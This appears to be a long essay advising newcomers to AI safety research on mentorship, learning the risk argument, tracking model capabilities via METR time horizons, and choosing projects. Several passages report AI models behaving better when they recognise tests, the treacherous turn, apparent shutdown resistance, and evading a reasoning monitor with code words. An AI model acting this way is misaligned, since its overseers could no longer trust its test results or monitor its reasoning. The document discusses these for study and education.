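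This is hard on newcomers, who need supervision to become independent but struggle to get it before then. Fellowships help some of them but are also selective. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best candidates rather than those it could improve most, because it wants people who will soon be able to lead research and mentor others. yams and colleagues gave a more practical reason. With a research phase of only ten weeks, MATS found it more reliable to admit people who were 90% of the way there than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. People with larger gaps have to close most of them before they apply.

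The shortage may be worse in permanent jobs than in fellowships. Kidd said that 275 people applied to mentor in a summer programme and that MATS turned down about 80% of them. He estimated that at least a hundred of those rejected meet its standard, and he passes their names to other programmes. Many researchers seem willing to advise someone for three months, which is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee.

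### Whether the gap lies with newcomers or employers

One could also read the same evidence as showing that employers are failing to teach newcomers who are capable of learning the work. Teichman found some large employers that clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits. yams and colleagues thought it relatively straightforward to develop someone with proven technical ability into an Iterator, given a problem to solve and a supportive community.

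Unfilled fellowship places are evidence against this view. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, but reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Because fellowships exist to train people, the empty places suggest that staff thought the remaining applicants were not ready even with a mentor's help. The staff may have been wrong. Żurek points out that reviewers have little time for each application and that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

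MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025, and their answers give some support to both views. Thirty-two said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than average, but they seem to have gained both skills and ways to demonstrate them.

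The amount of supervision available explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a research lead has two hours a week for a new colleague, and a newcomer needs five. If the organisation hires a second supervisor, the newcomer becomes employable without having learned anything. An employer's demand for independence therefore partly reflects its own staffing. Other gaps depend less on staffing. If a newcomer reports that her probe beat a baseline, but the baseline was badly tuned, the claim is misleading however many supervisors the organisation has, and one of them will have to spend time finding out why.

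### How well background predicts the gap

*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports the education levels of 1,296 people who applied to the last MATS cohort before summer 2026. About 35% had a bachelor's degree, 36% a master's and 28% a doctorate. Many applicants therefore had postgraduate training, but the figures don't show what they studied or where they had worked.

Education was a weak predictor of how fellows performed. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined education with programming scores and other application data, including reviewers' scores for the two later cohorts. Together, these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three. The analyst suggests that much depends on the mentor and the project. As with the programming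 scores, though, the data cover only people who were accepted.

A proper test would give the same mini-project to newcomers from each route, including people whom fellowships had rejected, and have experienced researchers mark the results without knowing which route each person took. Until someone runs that test, the table is only a guide to which evidence to collect first. People also combine routes. The physics graduate might have expected machine learning tools to be his main problem, but eight months of evening study had also given him a forum reader's gap, which was visible from the log rather than from his degree.

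## Learning the case for AI risk

A machine learning researcher can publish for years without knowing the case for AI risk. This gap begins to matter when she has to choose a safety project herself or decide how good a result needs to be.

### How the gap shows

Suppose the probe from the earlier example catches 97% of disguised harmful requests. If the threat is someone who asks once on impulse, that is very good. A determined attacker, though, will reword the request and try again. If every attempt has an independent 3% chance of getting past the probe, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

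1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which comes to 78% for 50 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company could ban the account after the first few. But a newcomer who can only say that her probe "makes models safer" won't think to ask which case she is in. She will report the 97% and stop.

*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* describes people who start projects of three months or more without a clear theory of change, often because getting better at machine learning has become their goal. Others adopt a senior researcher's agenda without learning why it matters, so they don't know what a solution would have to achieve. The post also warns against overcorrecting, since newcomers who insist on a complete theory of change before doing anything may never start.

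Newcomers can also misunderstand safety terms, because many sound like ordinary English. In alignment research, "scalable oversight" covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors, but an engineer may think it means monitoring a large number of outputs efficiently. A tool that lets one person read ten times as many transcripts doesn't help if that person can't tell a correct transcript from a subtly wrong one. Similarly, the argument about "self-preservation" is about planning, though the term suggests an animal's fear of death. A system can't finish its task once it's switched off, so a capable planner may have a reason to prevent that, whatever the task is. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims.

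A newcomer may also propose something that experts have discussed for years. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), johnswentworth wrote that the most common first idea is to train an AI to help align AI. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of this, such as training a model to interpret another model's internals or point out problems in its plans. He labelled the whole post subjective and tentative.

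In the comments, a user called evhub defended these ideas as reasonable directions, but called them "entire research topics unto themselves". Later work supports his view. Bowkis et al. and Carlsmith, both discussed earlier, wrote at length about automating alignment research. The newcomer's gap is not knowing the difficulties people have already found, such as how to check a helper's advice on a question that no human can answer, or what happens if the helper has aims of its own.

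### What machine learning experts know

The most direct evidence on this gap comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey in which 111 AI experts rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | All respondents | Academics |
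|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | 41% | 44% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. But the results show that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and that others had heard of it or knew a little about it.

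In the machine learning rows, more than 40% of these experts were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, the standard textbook account of what training does, so people can evidently do the work without knowing the term. Some may likewise know the ideas in the safety rows without knowing their names. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems.

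Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he ran the survey as his own project. He acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. If so, the gap among machine learning researchers is probably wider than the table shows. His comparisons with safety researchers are especially weak. They made up 9% of the sample and came mostly from that one fellowship. Their average answers are all exact sevenths, which suggests that the averages come from only seven people.

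Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The correlation could also arise because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

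In a small experiment, respondents rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. A few minutes of reading isn't equivalent to months of study, but a mentor shouldn't expect a sceptical colleague to change her mind just because she has seen the argument.

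Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so unfamiliarity does not imply indifference either. In a much larger survey, described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI and concluded that the existential threat was not the main concern. Both results can be true, because a person may take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

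### "Context" and unexplained rejections

Experienced professionals may first notice the gap when they are rejected and can't explain why. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* describes a highly skilled newcomer who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. The applicant was rejected in the first round and understood why only after attending a conference of the effective altruism movement, in which much of the field has its roots. The author calls what the applicant lacked "context", meaning familiarity with the field's concepts, organisations, leading figures and culture. BlueDot also names context as the biggest barrier for capable people entering the field.

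This explanation is plausible but hard to verify, because employers rarely tell applicants why they rejected them. In 2026, two people who were trying to enter the field published interviews with 18 professionals making the same change, who had worked for 15 years on average, and with 7 organisation leaders and talent specialists. Nine of the professionals said they didn't know which signals employers were looking for, and three organisations said they had trouble judging experience from outside the field. Competition must also account for many of the rejections, since one employer had received 670 applications for a single job. Most of the professionals came forward after the pair's earlier article about hiring problems, and people who had found jobs easily were probably less inclined to do so.

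How much context a newcomer needs depends on the job. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* suggests that context matters less in empirical research, information security and operations, and more in theory, strategy, fundraising and senior management. That seems right for an empirical researcher whose mentor chooses the question, but once she chooses her own questions, she has to supply the reasons for them herself.

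### What to learn, and in what order

Before reading anything, a newcomer can spend an hour writing down how she thinks AI could cause a catastrophe and what might prevent it. *7 traps* recommends writing naive hypotheses early, because other people's framings are hard to ignore after reading them. She can also return to her notes later to see how the reading has changed her views.

She can then learn one version of the main argument well enough to write out its premises. The table below sets out a common version, in which an AI system itself pursues harmful aims. The last column shows the answers to the closest question in Field's survey, which defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

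| Premise | What a sceptic might reply | Field's respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will build AGI soon enough for today's work to matter | It is too far off to worry about | 42% agreed with the sceptic |
| Such systems will pursue goals of their own | They will be tools, like other software | 37% agreed with the sceptic |
| Training can produce goals that developers did not intend and do not notice | A model that behaves well throughout training has good goals | No matching question |
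| Most goals give a system reasons to stay in operation and gain resources | Such drives appear only if somebody builds them in | 51% expected such drives to emerge |
| People could not reliably stop a system that behaved badly | They can always switch it off | 35% agreed with the sceptic |

Writing the five premises separately helps a newcomer find out where she disagrees. If she gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. She could therefore find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion, but a one in three chance of catastrophe would be ample reason to work on the problem. Other routes to catastrophe would need their own lists of premises. For example, someone could use a chatbot to build a weapon even if no AI system had goals of its own, and one of Field's respondents was more worried about slow damage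 to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

Next, she should read a case against the argument, preferably in the critic's own words. After that, she can take two or three threat models and ask which research would address each one and what that research assumes. Employers and funders told MATS in late 2025 that researchers would benefit from this broad view and from learning some forecasting and the economics of computing power. She can pick up technical terms as she meets them, and leave the names of organisations and prominent people until she applies for a job that requires them.

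Newcomers can get their first readings from a course, and BlueDot's courses headed the list of programmes that leaders recommended to 80,000 Hours. But a long compulsory syllabus may not help much. Fellows in one MATS cohort had to read an AI safety curriculum and attend discussion groups. According to yams and colleagues, they valued the curriculum less than later fellows valued a similar list of optional readings.

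Estimates of how long this takes range from weeks to years, partly because people have different goals. One organisation leader described a senior professional who learned enough in a few weeks to represent the organisation to outside institutions. *7 traps* claims that a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. johnswentworth guessed that a training programme he had run at MATS had saved the median participant about three years in developing the judgement needed to propose good research directions.

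A few newcomers can practice debate together by proposing a solution to alignment, looking for a way it would fail, repairing it and repeating. According to johnswentworth, newcomers often defend a plan by saying that a particular failure is unlikely, when they should ask what other failures would have the same cause. Suppose the plan is for a second model to read the first model's reasoning and look for deception, and somebody objects that the first model could use code words. Even if code words are improbable, the objection shows that the plan depends on readable reasoning, which could break down in many other ways.

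Two commenters on his post saw a danger in such exercises. Quintin Pope thought that the field dismisses useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. Radford Neal worried that someone who gets used to hearing a mentor explain why ideas fail may never notice when an explanation is wrong. johnswentworth replied that he gives his own students little feedback of this kind and prefers that they practise with peers. The group should write down each reason for rejecting an idea so that somebody can challenge it later.

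### A test of having learned it

A newcomer can test herself by explaining one threat model aloud in about five minutes, naming its weakest premise, and saying what evidence would change her mind. The person running the probe project might say:

> Someone with a little scientific training wants to make a weapon but keeps getting stuck. He disguises his questions to an AI model as coursework, and it solves the problems that would have stopped him. I am least confident in the premise that missing knowledge is what stops such people, because they may also lack materials or practical skill. I would take this threat much less seriously if novices with access to a model did no better at harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty than novices without it.

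One weak argument for AI risk is that models are becoming more powerful and bad actors could misuse them. It leaves out who would do what, so no experiment could provide evidence against it.

Since anyone can memorise a good answer, the mentor should change one of the facts. For example, he could ask what happens if the company publishes the model for anyone to download. Someone who understands her threat model will see that the attacker can now run the model without the probe, so her project no longer blocks him. The mentor can also ask which planned experiments she would drop if the weakest premise were false. If she would keep them all, the threat model probably didn't influence the plan.

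### Competence, agreement or membership

Some applicants suspect that "context" really means belonging to the right community. The 2026 interviews give this some support, as five people on the hiring side described screening questions about applicants' values that depended on attending events, taking part in known programmes or using the right vocabulary. The reading list in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* includes the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its effect on the effective altruism movement, a topic unrelated to the ability to design an experiment. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* says that volunteering, public writing and networking are easier for people who can afford a long period without a secure income.

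BlueDot points out that many AI safety organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies, so they look for people with another reason to stay. One hiring manager at a small safety group wrote that he doesn't mind whether applicants know the field's language or leading figures, but he does want them to take AI risk seriously and to agree that advanced AI may arrive fairly soon.

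A researcher who chooses her own questions needs to know the case for AI risk, because otherwise she can't tell which results would matter, but she doesn't need to agree with it. A well-informed sceptic who thinks the second premise in the table is false may be the best person to design an experiment on whether models pursue goals. She can also pass the five-minute test, since it requires her to identify a weak premise, not to have a particular level of concern. Employers could check what their screening questions measure by trying them on a few researchers who know the arguments well and reject them. If those researchers fail, the questions are selecting for agreement or group membership, and a capable applicant could fail for the same reason.

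## Bringing one's picture of current models up to date

A newcomer who learned the case for AI risk two years ago probably still knows the argument, but many of her examples of what models can and can't do will be wrong by now. She may plan a project around a weakness that developers have since fixed, or dismiss a threat because she thinks no model could carry out the steps. Some newcomers also answer questions about today's models from theory alone. Much of the theory of AI risk predates capable language models, and someone who knows it well may feel sure what a model would do without ever trying one. Spending an evening using a current model would often correct either mistake.

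### How fast a belief ages

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure of how fast they improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form,

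p(success) = σ(k · (log h − log t)),

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* sets how steeply success falls off, and σ is the logistic function from the probe example. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, and METR calls *h* its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't work for two hours, and when it succeeds it is typically several times faster than a person.

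If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a belief that was right *m* months ago is now too low by a factor of

2^(m/d).

If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months, a year-old estimate is too low by a factor of eight. Someone who remembers models managing one-hour tasks a year ago should expect them to manage eight-hour tasks today.

Four months is only one possible doubling time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks and got different doubling times for different starting years. The last two columns below show what the formula gives for those results.

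| Models included | Doubling time | Picture 6 months old | Picture 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 times too low | 3.6 times too low |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 times too low | 6.9 times too low |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 times too low | 17 times too low |

Two of the models show the same pace. METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. Doubling every four months would have turned 60 minutes into about 285 over those nine months. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its method, so these aren't its latest figures.

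The growth rate is better established than any single model's time horizon. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the set of tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A newcomer can therefore be more confident in the claim that models handle much longer tasks than they did last year than in the claim that they handle tasks of exactly eight hours.

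METR also has few very long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Multiplying a 16-hour horizon by eight therefore doesn't justify concluding that next year's models will do three weeks of work.

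Increasing the length of tasks a model can do by the same factor doesn't always require the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

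### Where a picture can be too high

Benchmark scores also rose quickly in 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and reported in November that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, that year's progress would have taken about two years. Anthropic had also finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so even a newcomer who tries every public model can't see everything developers already have.

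But models don't improve equally at everything. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. This is compatible with METR's results, because METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score and cautions that most jobs aren't like that.

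METR tried some less tidy tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

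A newcomer with an old picture should raise her estimates of what models can do more for work a computer can check, such as code with tests, than for work that depends on judgement. She can't tell from a task's length alone whether a model can do it. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

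### Research lines that have fallen out of favour

Newcomers can waste more time by being out of date about the field than by being out of date about the models. In September 2025, Neel Nanda wrote that newcomers who had followed interpretability from a distance were often well out of date, and that he often saw them take up work he no longer considered productive.

Researchers who study toy models train a very small network on a precisely defined task, such as addition on a clock face, and try to work out the method it has learned. Because the task is simple, they can compare that method with a known solution. Nanda, who did some of this work, thinks it has established that such networks can sometimes be understood. He doubts that further findings will carry over to real models because he thinks they are too different.

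A circuit is a small set of components inside a model that together produce a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by altering or disabling components and checking whether the behaviour changes. Nanda still recommends learning these techniques, but many papers have now found circuits, usually with no obvious next step. The components often had no single clear meaning, so the circuits explained less than people had hoped. He wants new papers to use circuits to reveal something deeper about the model.

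A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry will match a concept people can recognise. Many papers, including some of Nanda's, made small improvements to the design or applied it to one more task. He thinks this work was reasonable while the method might have transformed the field, but that the method has turned out less useful than he had hoped.

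In December 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced that, over the past year, it had given up complete reverse engineering of models as its main goal. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it spent much of 2024 measuring how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced activations with few dictionary entries, and learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing whether a probe built from a few dictionary entries worked better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, as it should if the entries were real concepts. Usually it didn't. The team still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody had thought to look for. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

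Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that future systems may be very different from today's, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works. He also thinks circuit research is still advancing. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret. One commenter replied that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that Gao's goal was hardly different from the pragmatic one if he would settle for partial understanding.

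Toy models also have defenders, including the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. One model with 432 parameters finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has put substantial effort into this model without fully understanding it, and the largest one it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC concludes that researchers have spent too little time trying to understand small models completely, though a pessimist could take the same result as a reason to give up. ARC also concludes that models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy to understand before researchers can understand models with billions.

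Other critics object to how the pragmatic approach picks projects. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone can state in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only the work that wins that comparison will survive, even if other work produced more understanding.

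These disagreements are about what interpretability is for, and experiments haven't settled them. But they give little support to the projects Nanda was warning newcomers about. Gao and ARC know why earlier work fell short, and they hold their own work to a stricter standard. A newcomer has a defensible project if she can name the latest result on toy models and the difficulty she means to attack. If she only admired a paper from 2022, she should read the work that followed it. The warning matters less for a throwaway mini-project meant for learning. Nanda also says he may be wrong about any of these directions.

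### Testing an older framework

A framework that predates today's models may still be right about them. A newcomer can check by working out what it predicts about a model that people can run now. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn". An AI system whose aims conflict with its developers' would behave well while they could still correct it, because that would lead them to trust it with more power. Bostrom had much more capable systems in mind, but any system that did this would have to behave differently when it believed people were checking. If present models have begun to do that, their test results should improve as they get better at recognising tests, even if their behaviour elsewhere doesn't.

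*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

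The result fits the prediction about tests, but it isn't evidence of a hidden long-term aim, which a treacherous turn also requires. Training may have rewarded good behaviour only in situations that look like tests. Subtracting the direction could also have disturbed the model in other ways, and Nanda's team calls ruling this out a core difficulty. A useful next experiment would check whether the misbehaviour serves the same aim in different situations. If it doesn't, the simpler explanation becomes more likely.

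The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that models will resist being switched off, and some had appeared to do so. Colleagues of Nanda's investigated, starting with simple changes to the prompt, and he describes their work as debunking the assumption that self-preservation was the cause. Anyone who had cited these incidents as confirmation of the theory would have been wrong about why they happened, though more capable planners might still behave as it predicts.

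People who reject the old frameworks can be out of date too. Someone who dismissed treacherous turns as science fiction in 2022, because no chatbot then seemed to notice when it was being tested, formed that opinion before there was much to observe.

### A routine for staying current

Announcements of new models rarely cover exactly what a newcomer needs to know, so she also needs to test the models herself. She can keep about ten small tasks from her own work, such as a bug she once spent an afternoon on, a flawed experiment to criticise and a research question to narrow down. Whenever a major developer releases a model, she runs the tasks on it and on the best models from two competitors. At least three of the tasks should be ones she expects every model to fail, since a set that models always pass can't show improvement.

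A newcomer should use the strongest model she can afford. In September 2025, Nanda told learners that the best paid models were far better than free ones, and recommended GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. He expected this advice to go out of date quickly. Someone who follows that list in late 2026 will be using models more than a year old.

For each task, the newcomer saves the full transcript, with the model's name, the date and the tools it had, because the same model can do better or worse depending on the software around it. METR estimated GPT-4o's time horizon at 9.2 minutes with one testing system and 6.0 with another. Before she writes that a model can't do something, she should try a second prompt or set of tools. She should also read several transcripts from start to finish, because she can't learn from a score whether the model misunderstood the question, ran out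 of time or noticed that it was a test.

Developers report their own tests of a new model in its system card. A newcomer doesn't need to read every card in full, but she can read the part closest to her topic and compare it with the previous card, checking whether the tests changed as well as the scores. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.5 times. Six weeks later METR put the figure for Anthropic at about 2, which surprised many people, though readers of the card had less reason to be surprised.

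Before each round of tests, she writes down the probability that the model will succeed at each task. Afterwards she can compute a Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where *p* is her probability and *o* is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. She should also add up her probabilities. If they come to 4.5 for the ten tasks and the model completes eight, her picture was too low, and if it completes two, she has been believing too many announcements.

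Recording a belief as a number makes it possible to see later how wrong it was, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether a prediction of "a modest speed-up" was right. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of 2, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, so the top of Greenblatt's range was about the same as the bottom of METR's.

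A newcomer has probably let the routine lapse if her newest saved transcript is more than three months old. By then, with a doubling time of four months, her estimates are about 1.7 times too low. She may also notice that she says "models can't do that" without naming a model or a date, or that her experiments still use whichever model the tutorial used. Another sign is that every release surprises her in the same direction, yet she barely changes her next set of probabilities. A mentor can check by asking for the transcript from the last time she saw a model do something she had predicted it couldn't.

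## Choosing and scoping a first project

Knowing what current models can do rules out some projects, but a newcomer still has to find one worth doing. Those who choose for themselves tend either to set out to solve alignment without knowing what to do first, or to finish a neat machine learning study in two months and be unable to say what it has to do with safety. johnswentworth's *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) describes a similar split between people who never turn their abstract ideas into anything definite and people who settle too early on a makeshift definition of what they are studying.

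### Projects that set out to solve alignment

Someone who has just learned the case for AI risk may feel that only a full solution is worth working on. A grand project is also comfortable because it needs no computing power and no early result can show that it is failing.

A newcomer might propose to "train an overseer that guarantees more capable models are honest". This proposal spans at least three research fields: what honesty means for a model, how a weaker system can check a stronger one, and whether anyone can guarantee anything about a large neural network. Nicholas Kross, commenting on johnswentworth's post about newcomers' usual first ideas, admitted to the same mistake of treating research topics as research ideas.

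johnswentworth had started with a common idea too. His was a variant of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system has to learn what a person wants while helping them. He guesses, from very limited data, that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful.

A mentor can recognise a grand project by asking the newcomer what she will do this week and which result would make her give up the idea. If she plans to read more and can't think of such a result, she has a topic rather than a project. Another sign is a component, such as "a reliable lie detector", that she describes only by what it must achieve.

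Proposing whole solutions and looking for ways they would fail is still a good exercise, and *7 traps* recommends noting the barriers they all run into. In *abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, tsvibt suggests that beginners do this before they work on components. Otherwise they won't learn to spot a shell game, in which a proposal seems to solve one part of the problem but only moves the difficulty to another. A few afternoons of this can give a newcomer a list of barriers to choose from.

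Conceptual researchers can narrow a problem by assuming that part of it is already solved. According to *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay on the history of the field, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the institute's work in 2015 as asking what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, a newcomer could assume that a model's overseer can read every step of its reasoning in plain English. If she still can't say which steps would count as dishonest, she has found a smaller question she can work on with pen and paper.

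### Machine learning projects with no bearing on safety

A tractable project produces plots in the first week, and other people can see that it is going well. johnswentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) uses two imaginary graduates to describe how this could shape a whole field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its overseers can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, realizes she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on AI debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If enough people follow these two paths, most researchers will end up on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. The post calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because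 he can see there.

Suppose a newcomer has a model check each answer twice before replying, and its score on TruthfulQA rises from 61% to 66%. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. She writes up the result as research on honesty. But a model can also score better because it knows more or reasons better, and her result doesn't show whether the model would lie about something it knows.

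Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this confusion was. They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then compared the order of the models on this score with their order on various safety benchmarks, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

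ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A correlation of 100% means that both lists have the same order, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
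| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

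For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capabilities. A developer could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But more capable models did worse on the sycophancy benchmark, so a newcomer working on sycophancy couldn't expect it to disappear as models become more capable.

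These findings are about models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama-3 70B, and the correlations may be different now. The paper recommends measuring them again as training methods change. Also, a low correlation doesn't by itself make a benchmark good.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful in some experiments. GPQA was designed partly for testing whether human experts can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment can keep the model fixed and measure how often the supervisor ends up with the right answer, which is different from the model's own score. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often abandoned rules like this in later work. A newcomer can at least follow the rule in her own study and report both the supervisor's accuracy and the model's.

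The paper gives three reasons why capability work passes for safety research. Companies want to look responsible, researchers adapt their grant applications to what funders want, and people assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is relevant to safety. The last reason probably affects newcomers most, because they often choose a topic by copying someone they admire.

*What just happened?* argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Its author joined OpenAI in 2021 and remembers hearing that WebGPT, a project to let a language model browse the internet, would help safety because models that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on it, and the essay describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought billions of dollars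 into AI development. The account is one participant's view, written to criticize the field, and people still disagree about how much alignment research contributed to ChatGPT's success. Still, it shows how easily people can find a plausible safety argument for a project. A newcomer's small study is unlikely to speed up AI much, but the same kind of argument could lead her to waste several months.

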